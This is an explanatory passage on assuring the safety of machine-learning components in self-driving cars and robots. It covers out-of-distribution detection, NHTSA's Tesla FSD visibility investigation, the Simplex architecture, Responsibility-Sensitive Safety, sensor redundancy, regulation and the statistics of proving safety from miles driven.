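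Learning to detect abnormal inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, in this case, fully connected networks, a basic type in which every node receives all the outputs of the previous layer, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. But there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with about 24,000 digits, so no training set could come close to covering them.

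The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues found that a detector can learn to identify abnormal images when they clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style. For example, a network trained on street scenes might learn to reject hospital X-rays, but a person in costume on an ordinary street is harder to detect. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

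Whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable also depends on how strictly learnability is defined. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. Several of the negative results become positive under their weaker, "non-uniform" definition, which allows the amount of training data needed to differ from case to case. However, an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

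Engineers can avoid part of the problem by naming an abnormal condition, such as fog, and collecting labelled images of it. Recognising that condition is then ordinary classification, so the impossibility theorems, which assume training without abnormal examples, don't apply.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if abnormal frames are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is abnormal, and the detector catches 95 per cent of abnormal frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones. In a million frames:

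| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, so the detector would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random abnormal one. Fang and colleagues note that AUC doesn't depend on how common abnormal inputs are. The detector in the example would have an AUC of about 0.97 out of 1, and a developer who saw only that figure might think it ready for the road.

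The same detector is much more useful where abnormal frames are common. If 1 frame in 10 is abnormal, as might happen on a foggy morning, 91 per cent of its alarms are correct. Engineers can therefore combine it with a weather forecast or the position of the sun, and give its alarms more weight when fog or glare is likely.

They can also wait for several flagged frames in a row. But low sun can stay in the camera's view for minutes, so false alarms tend to persist, as do failures to detect a pedestrian. Waiting also uses up time the vehicle may need to brake.

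A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more abnormal frames. Suppose it cuts false alarms to 1 normal frame in 10,000 but catches only 60 per cent of abnormal frames. The million frames then produce 60 correct alarms and only about 100 false ones, but the detector misses 40 abnormal frames instead of 5.

The right alarm threshold depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. At the original threshold there are about 105 false alarms for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if the benefit when the alarm is correct is at least 105 times the harm when it is false. Slowing from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour might meet that condition, but emergency braking on a motorway probably wouldn't. If the vehicle responds in stages, starting with mild slowing, engineers can keep a more sensitive detector.

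Drivers who hear repeated false alarms learn to ignore all alarms, including correct ones. Developers may respond by making the alarm quieter or delaying the vehicle's reaction, as Uber did with its one-second wait before braking at Tempe.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

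In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Notebookcheck. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. On 18 March 2026, in a second notice with the same title (2026), NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is now that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

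In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 28 metres. Stopping takes about 48 metres if the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so the warning comes too late even for a driver who reacts instantly.

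The limits of learning theory do not easily explain these failures. In its first questions to Tesla, NHTSA called sun glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common", so a developer can collect examples of them. A camera-only car has a practical problem because its monitor must assess the cameras using the same images that the glare has degraded. With a working radar, the software could check whether the radar detects a car that the cameras miss.

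Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean it would have prevented them, and even if it had, six crashes would remain. The nine crashes also do not show how often the system fails, because they exclude cases where a driver got a timely warning and took over. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

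To measure the detector properly, an engineer would need the four counts in the base-rate example: abnormal frames caught, abnormal frames missed, normal frames flagged and normal frames passed. NHTSA asks for these counts in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, for two pieces of software called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks for their thresholds and the number of training images with fog, glare and dust. The request about training images suggests that both are learned components, which may fail in fog for the same reason as the perception they monitor.

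In the letter, NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had made the system miss more real problems. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking out of the window could easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had good evidence that the old alert sounded too often, and NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

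Tesla says drivers know they are responsible. KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* reports that Tesla pointed to its owner's manual and other material, where it tells drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. The company also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means using the raw sensor readings, it could preserve detail that normal image processing discards. It would help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the lens.

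Tesla's advertising weakens its argument about the manual. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA listed the reply among 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. The agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they, as drivers, were responsible for stepping in.

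Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version.

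The 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon-counting, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false braking. The counts for the two failsafes were still due in August. An engineering analysis can be the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), but NHTSA had not announced a recall when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation in October.

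Tesla has begun releasing version 15 of FSD to a limited number of owners. According to The Geek's *Tesla показала, как её автомобили теперь видят мир*, the company claims that the new version behaves better in difficult weather and has improved 25-fold on a measure of critical driver interventions. Neither claim is about how early the car warns its driver when the cameras can't see.

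## Limiting how much depends on the learned component

A car that can't detect when glare has blinded its cameras is dangerous mainly because nothing else in the car can override them. Designers can give this ability to a simpler component that engineers can specify and verify in the usual way. The learned component still handles the tasks that only it can do, but the safety case depends mostly on the simpler one.

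### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They run the fast one first and let it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A short verified program then checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

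A command to a motor is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is right. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system carries out the complex controller's command. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its second controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had worked for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older rules can handle.

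Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines this way. The first is a Furuta pendulum, a free-swinging rod on the end of a motor-driven arm. The arm has to keep moving to hold the rod upright. A small neural network normally does the balancing, with a conventional controller as the backup. The researchers estimated in advance from which states the backup can bring the rod upright again. The state **x** consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the rod and how fast each angle is changing. The estimated region is

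**x**ᵀ*P***x** < 1,

where *P* is a table of constants, chosen to make the region as large as possible without including states the backup can't handle.

With only the rod's angle in degrees and speed in degrees per second, and invented constants, the left-hand side might be (angle ÷ 10)² + (speed ÷ 50)². At 6 degrees and 30 degrees per second, its value is 0.72, so the network keeps control. At 8 degrees and 40 degrees per second, the value is 1.28, so the backup takes over. Nesti and colleagues returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers wouldn't keep swapping. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards a fall, the monitor switched to the backup, and the backup steadied it.

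The researchers acknowledge that their monitor checks only where the rod is now, so a single bad command could carry it out of the recoverable region before the next check. A stricter monitor would check the predicted next state. They left this out because there was too little computing time and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

The second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor. No equations covered everything that might appear in its way, so its monitor uses distances measured by lidar. As an obstacle gets closer, the backup limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Neither the monitor nor the backup uses a camera or a learned component. In tests, the rover stopped for a wall it was approaching at nearly its top speed of 3 metres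 per second, and for a cardboard box that the researchers threw in front of it. It also finished the course when they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack.

The protection at the sides is weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They argued that this was safe because the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. The safety argument therefore depended partly on the learned component, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover still reached the end, but one successful run is little evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 metres per second.

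### How good the backup has to be

Sha's engineers verify the backup before the machine runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, contrasts this with a second approach, in which software calculates during operation what the backup would do from the present state, and the machine can always return to the last plan that ended safely. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. The proof depends on predicting motion correctly. That is reasonable for aircraft, because engineers know the equations that govern their flight well, but nobody has such equations for pedestrians.

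A backup that can recover from only a few states also restricts the learned controller, because the monitor has to intervene often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving a mobile robot several backups and calculating, while the robot is moving, which states they can recover from in current conditions. This gives the learned controller more freedom when conditions are good.

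The designer must also decide whether the backup ever returns control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently, which would end a taxi's journey. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation to make it safer. Retraining normally undermines an earlier safety assessment, but less so here because the assessment depends on the monitor and the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same kind of switching for machines controlled by large general-purpose models.

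The quality of the learned component still matters because the monitor and backup can fail too. Suppose the combination fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the learned component makes an error that requires it once every 100 hours, the machine has a dangerous failure about once in a million hours. If the component makes such an error every hour, the machine has a dangerous failure about once in 10,000 hours.

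### Scanners around industrial robots

Factories use the simplest form of this design. A robot arm may use a learned model to grasp parcels while a laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around it. If someone walks in, a separate safety controller stops the arm regardless of the model's output. Neither the scanner nor the controller uses machine learning. Certified scanners commonly meet Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

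Engineers can calculate how far out the scanner has to detect people. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a person covers 0.8 metres in that time. Engineers add an allowance for someone leaning in with an outstretched arm. If the allowance is 0.85 metres, the protected zone has to extend 1.65 metres beyond the robot arm's reach.

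This protection reduces production time. If 30 people an hour walk through the zone and each causes a 20-second stop, the robot stands still for 10 minutes in every hour. Less time is lost if the arm slows when people are at a distance and stops only when they come close, which is also how the rover's zones work.

A scanner protects people from being hit by the arm but not from other harms a bad decision can cause. If the grasping model picks up a heavy parcel by a loose flap, the parcel may come loose as the arm swings and land outside the protected zone. A scanner also can't detect that a household robot is serving someone a cup of bleach instead of tea. Stopping the robot when people come near also fails when its job is to work next to them. A household robot that stopped whenever someone came within 1.65 metres couldn't hand anyone a cup.

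### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to the floor is safe once it stops moving, but many machines are not. If someone cuts the power to a walking robot, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. If a rigid object 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the ground at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. The robot has to keep balancing while it stops or lowers itself to the ground, so its balance controller is part of the emergency stop. If that controller is learned, the emergency stop depends on a learned component, which the designers wanted to avoid. Nesti and colleagues avoided this with the pendulum because a conventional controller could balance it.

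Aircraft can't stop in mid-air either. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, has a fixed backup manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. This works partly because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty.

A car on a motorway has no equally simple manoeuvre. If it stops in its lane, another car may hit it from behind. Waymo's taxis have also blocked streets by stopping in floods. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find the hard shoulder, check that it is clear and steer into it without hitting a motorcyclist. This requires much of the perception that the backup was meant to avoid. Engineers can keep the backup simple by only letting it stop the car in its lane, or they can let it pull over, which makes it harder to verify.

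### Detecting obstacles without learning

A car's backup system must at least detect that something is in the way. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a white trailer or a crash barrier. The fourth, in which the software kept changing how it classified a pedestrian, matches the Tempe crash.

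Bansal and colleagues add a second obstacle detector to a car that already has a learned one. The second detector uses only geometry. It removes the ground points from the lidar data and groups the rest into obstacles, without classifying them. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned detector missed, the car can brake.

The advantage of geometry is that engineers can work out what the detector will find. In a simplified example, Bansal and colleagues suppose that it always finds an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. With invented values of *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the detector finds anything at least 60 centimetres high at 50 metres, but finds an obstacle 30 centimetres high only within 20 metres. If the car must stop for 30-centimetre obstacles, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8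 metres per second squared, its speed *v* has to satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 16 ≤ 20,

which gives about 14.3 metres per second, or 52 kilometres an hour. No comparable calculation exists for a learned pedestrian detector. The cost is also visible, since the car can't go faster without a better lidar or better brakes.

Bansal and colleagues also argue formally that avoiding collisions doesn't require classification. The car only has to stay out of the areas that obstacles occupy, so it doesn't need to know which area belongs to a bin and which to a woman. This is correct for the areas they occupy now, but a woman, unlike a bin, may step into the road, so the backup has to make assumptions about movement. Assuming that everything moves as fast as a person can run would make the car pass every bin very slowly, while assuming that obstacles stay put would make it brake late for the woman. Bansal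 and colleagues accept that classification improves tracking and route planning. Their detector is therefore most useful against the errors in their review, where the car drove into something large that it had not detected.

The guarantee also holds only under stated constraints. If fog scatters the lidar's beam, the height formula no longer applies, and something has to detect the fog.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

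Engineers can give the planner rules that it must never break, instead of providing a backup controller. Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes camera systems for cars, published one such set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They start from five principles that most drivers would accept, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited, and turn them into formulas. They promise only that a car won't cause a crash. It could still be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it.

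The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car goes on accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² ÷ 2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f² ÷ 2*b*_f,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake by at least *b*ᵣ, and the front car by at most *b*_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

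Suppose the taxi and the car ahead are both travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The taxi responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 4, while the front car brakes by at most 8. The gap is then

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 metres.

As soon as the gap becomes smaller than this, the taxi has to respond within half a second and brake by at least 4 metres per second squared until the gap is safe again. The gap was just long enough for that response when it first became unsafe, so the taxi stops in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their proof on this argument and extend it to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies such rules, including the one for oncoming cars. With the same values, two oncoming cars would need a gap of almost 80 metres.

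### Testing the distance rules

The proof holds only if the assumed numbers are right. If the road is slightly slippery and the taxi can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe gap grows from 26 to 36 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critical study of RSS, concludes that such variation makes it difficult to guarantee safety while keeping the car at an acceptable speed. The front car may also have better brakes than assumed.

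Designers could make the most cautious assumption, that the front car can stop instantly. The last term would then disappear and the gap would grow to about 40 metres, so the road would carry less traffic. With cars 4.5 metres long, one lane at this speed carries about 1,790 cars an hour with the 26-metre gap and 1,220 with the 40-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the assumed values, because the choice is about how much caution society wants.

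RSS also relies on the planner having the correct positions and speeds of other road users. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if a car follows the rules and the assumptions hold, only sensing failures can lead to an accident. The paper presents this as an advantage, because engineers can ignore any sensing error that doesn't stop the car from obeying the rules. If the taxi is 60 metres behind another car, for example, a 5-metre error in the measured distance does no harm. When the gap is smaller, the taxi can allow for such errors. If perception may overestimate the distance by up to 10 per cent, a reported gap of 28.3 metres ensures a true gap of at least 25.7 metres, the unrounded value.

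The rules therefore give engineers part of the specification that perception lacks, since they state how accurate a distance has to be. But no extra margin helps if the detector misses the car ahead, because the planner then has no distance to put into the formula. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS breaks safety down into conditions that software can check. Even when a condition is correct, the software may check it using a wrong distance if learned perception supplies the values.

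Whether the taxi avoids the woman stepping out from between two parked vans depends even more on its assumptions than on its sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could hardly move if it had to expect the worst from every hidden space, so RSS lets it assume that hidden road users behave reasonably. In their example, the taxi may assume that a child behind a parked car won't jump out. A taxi could follow this rule and still hit the child, and under RSS it would not be responsible. A hazard analysis that starts from the injury would instead require the taxi to slow down beside parked vans. Engineers can get the same result from RSS by setting stricter values for hidden pedestrians, but the proof doesn't require this.

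### Redundancy and shared failures

Since every one of these designs needs some perception, engineers often use several independent channels, so that one can detect what another misses. Suppose two channels each miss 1 dangerous situation in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same one with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If a tenth of each channel's misses are shared, because the same cause defeats both channels, those alone occur once in 10,000 situations. The combined system is a hundred times worse than the simple multiplication suggests.

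The table also includes false alarms, on the assumptions that each channel reports 1 in 1,000 harmless situations as dangerous, that false alarms are independent, and that a shared cause makes every channel fail at once.

| Arrangement | Misses per million dangers, independent | Misses per million dangers, a tenth shared | False alarms per million harmless situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
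| Two channels, brake if either reports danger | 1 | 101 | 1,999 |
| Three channels, brake if two agree | 3 | 102 | 3 |

A third channel almost eliminates false alarms, but it does nothing about shared misses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this kind of voting to reduce the amount of testing. They want at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours, which would take about a billion hours of driving to test directly. They propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with a probability of at most *p* per hour, the probability that the combined system makes either kind is at most

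6*cp*².

The factor *c* measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance, so it is 1 if they are independent. Then *p* can be about 1 in 77,000, and around 100,000 hours of data per subsystem are enough.

The result depends heavily on *c*. If a tenth of the errors are shared, two subsystems fail together with probability 0.1*p*, so *c* is 0.1 ÷ *p* and the limit is 0.6*p*. Each subsystem would then have to go 600 million hours between errors, which removes almost all of the reduction in testing. The shorter, 100,000-hour test couldn't reveal the problem, because it would contain only one or two errors of each kind per subsystem, too few to show whether they coincide.

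Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect a low *c*. Metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera. In fog, a camera may miss things, while lidar may report objects that aren't there, so the two make opposite mistakes. But bad conditions can make sensors fail together even when the sensors don't influence each other. Suppose fog is present in 1 per cent of situations, and each channel misses 9 per cent of dangers in fog and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Each channel then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. If the channels' errors in fog are independent of each other, both fail together in about 81 situations per million, compared with 1 per million if their failures were independent across all situations.

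Different networks can also share blind spots. Salay and colleagues suggest using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. But all eight detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed more children than adults, so a group of them could agree that the road is clear when a child is on it. Different sensors can also miss the same person, as when a parked van hides the woman from both the taxi's camera and its lidar.

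### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose company sells camera systems, list the main advantages of cameras as low price, high resolution and texture. Texture lets software read lane markings and traffic lights and judge what a pedestrian intends to do. Carmakers can also put a cheap system in millions of cars, which then collect more examples of rare situations. People drive mainly by sight, so cameras evidently capture most of the information a driver needs.

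Elon Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when they disagree it is unclear which one the software should rely on. The table shows this problem for two channels, where braking whenever either one reports danger doubles the car's false alarms. Bansal and colleagues likewise blame some past collisions partly on unforeseen interactions in software that merges data from several sensors. They still add a lidar check, but keep it separate from the merged data so that engineers can analyse it on its own.

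Waymo replies that cameras "aren't enough", and cites more than 200 million miles of driving without anyone at the wheel. Its cars had three types of sensor and a detailed map, so those miles don't show how they would have done with cameras alone. The way cameras fail is better support for Waymo's position. Fog affects all the cameras on a car at once, and low sun may affect several, so adding cameras does little to reduce the misses they share. The crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating involve this weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves add radar and lidar for safety, because estimating distance from a flat image is difficult and cameras are sensitive to light.

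Relying on cameras alone may be a sensible way to save money when a vehicle has an attentive driver, because the driver is a second channel for detecting hazards. A driverless taxi has no second channel unless its designers build one in. Without one, its camera system would have to miss far fewer hazards than any published pedestrian detector does.

### End-to-end driving

A similar disagreement concerns end-to-end networks, which turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging them. They argued that any parts an engineer identifies inside such a network may change completely after retraining on slightly different data, so inspecting the old network would reveal little about the new one. They also cited work showing that an end-to-end network can need exponentially more training data than one built from separate parts.

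Tesla and Wayve, a British company, both defend the end-to-end approach. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that dividing the task loses information that nobody thought to pass on. A perception module might report "bird" both for chickens about to cross the road and for geese standing still, but the car should respond differently to each. A single network can learn the difference from video without anyone defining categories for it. Wayve argues that a car that learns to drive in general, without a detailed map, can move to a new city more easily. Both arguments concern how well the car drives rather than safety assurance. A network that drives better could still save more lives than a system that engineers understand but that drives worse.

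Waymo accepts part of this argument. It justifies its move to fewer, larger models by arguing that data are a better guide than "brittle human priors". In its 2025 description, Waymo reports that it can train the whole chain end to end, but it keeps inspectable outputs between the sensors and the steering, and the separate layer that checks each proposed path.

This resembles Simplex, but the separation is weaker. Sha's monitor is simple enough to verify, whereas Waymo's layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The layer may also be less independent than Waymo describes. According to the 2025 account, the model that generates the car's path also produces signals for checking that path. If the layer relies on those signals and the model has missed the woman, the layer may approve a path straight through her. Waymo has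 published too little detail to settle this. A learned checker could still be better than a simple one at catching complicated mistakes, and the company may combine it with fixed rules. But engineers can't verify it the way they verify the rover's zones, so they need to measure how often it and the main software fail together.

Sha's design also weakens the objection to end-to-end driving. His monitor doesn't depend on the internal workings of the complex controller, which could be one network or twenty modules. A developer could therefore use an end-to-end network and still base most of the safety case on a separate lidar check. The "safety envelope" suggested by Salay and colleagues, a set of known safe behaviours from which the learned component must choose, would allow something similar. However, the separate check needs its own sensors and computing power, which reduces the simplicity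 and low cost that attract developers to end-to-end driving.

### Law and standards

European law gives robot manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, covers industrial robots and other machines, while cars have their own approval rules. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) counts six categories that need an outside assessor. The two that concern machine learning are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in.

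A parcel robot with a learned grasping model and a conventional scanner falls into neither category. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera that has learned to recognise people, an outside body may have to assess it, depending on how the phrase "self-evolving" is interpreted. The phrase plainly covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it is debatable whether it also covers a detector whose parameters stay fixed after it leaves the factory. Engineers find both kinds hard to verify.

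In July 2026, the EU changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with its AI Act. The technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation. Without this change, a vision system for detecting people could have needed two separate assessments, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that studies workplace risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add the requirements through further legal acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

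That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies but may not yet contain its detailed AI requirements. Its general safety requirements apply throughout, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act where these exist. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised AI standards are available yet under the Regulation and the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

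ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, also encourages separation, though it offers guidance and doesn't set requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how much they affect a safety function. The categories range from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI separated well enough that it can't affect the function. An intermediate category covers AI outside the safety function that can still increase how often the function has to act, like the learned component that needed rescuing every hour. The report also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them.

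The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document. Designers can make the robot stop when someone enters the workspace, make it keep a minimum distance from people that depends on its speed, or limit how hard it can press against or hit them. All three methods work without anyone checking what the robot's planning software has learned.

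Most of these rules are written for machines that are stable once they stop, so they don't fit walking robots well. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The group has to define a safe stop for a machine that falls over without power, and decide what evidence to accept for a balance controller trained on examples or by trial and error.

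## Evidence from operation: how many miles show that a system is safe

Records of real journeys can provide evidence of safety where specifications and proofs fall short. An analyst can count crashes per million miles without defining a pedestrian or listing rare situations, because driving on real streets exposes the vehicle to situations at their natural frequency. The count also includes failures that tests of single parts tend to miss.

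Serious crashes are rare, so it takes a very long driving record to show that a system is safe. Developers have to collect most of that record after release, when people on the street are already exposed to the software's mistakes.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose a fleet has an unknown average rate of *r* deaths per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

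An analyst wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*. The fleet must therefore drive so far without a death that a fleet with a rate of *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. The distance is

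2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles.

If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, found by solving (1 + *rn*)e^(−*rn*) = 0.05. With two deaths, it is 578 million. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of showing only that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car also takes longer to assess. To show that a fleet kills people at a tenth of the human rate, a company would need 2.75 billion miles without a death.

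Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show before release, through test driving alone, that their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The software engineer Lorenzo Strigini defended this conclusion in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He pointed out that the calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Moving a fleet to a harder city or installing new software breaks this assumption.

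### Very rare failures

Aviation engineers had already faced this problem with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

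The two NASA researchers also asked whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating from the drop in failures during debugging. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

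Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The paper adds that IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing but says that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

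A short calculation shows how modest. Suppose an assessor starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for *T* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

*T* ÷ (*T* + *s*).

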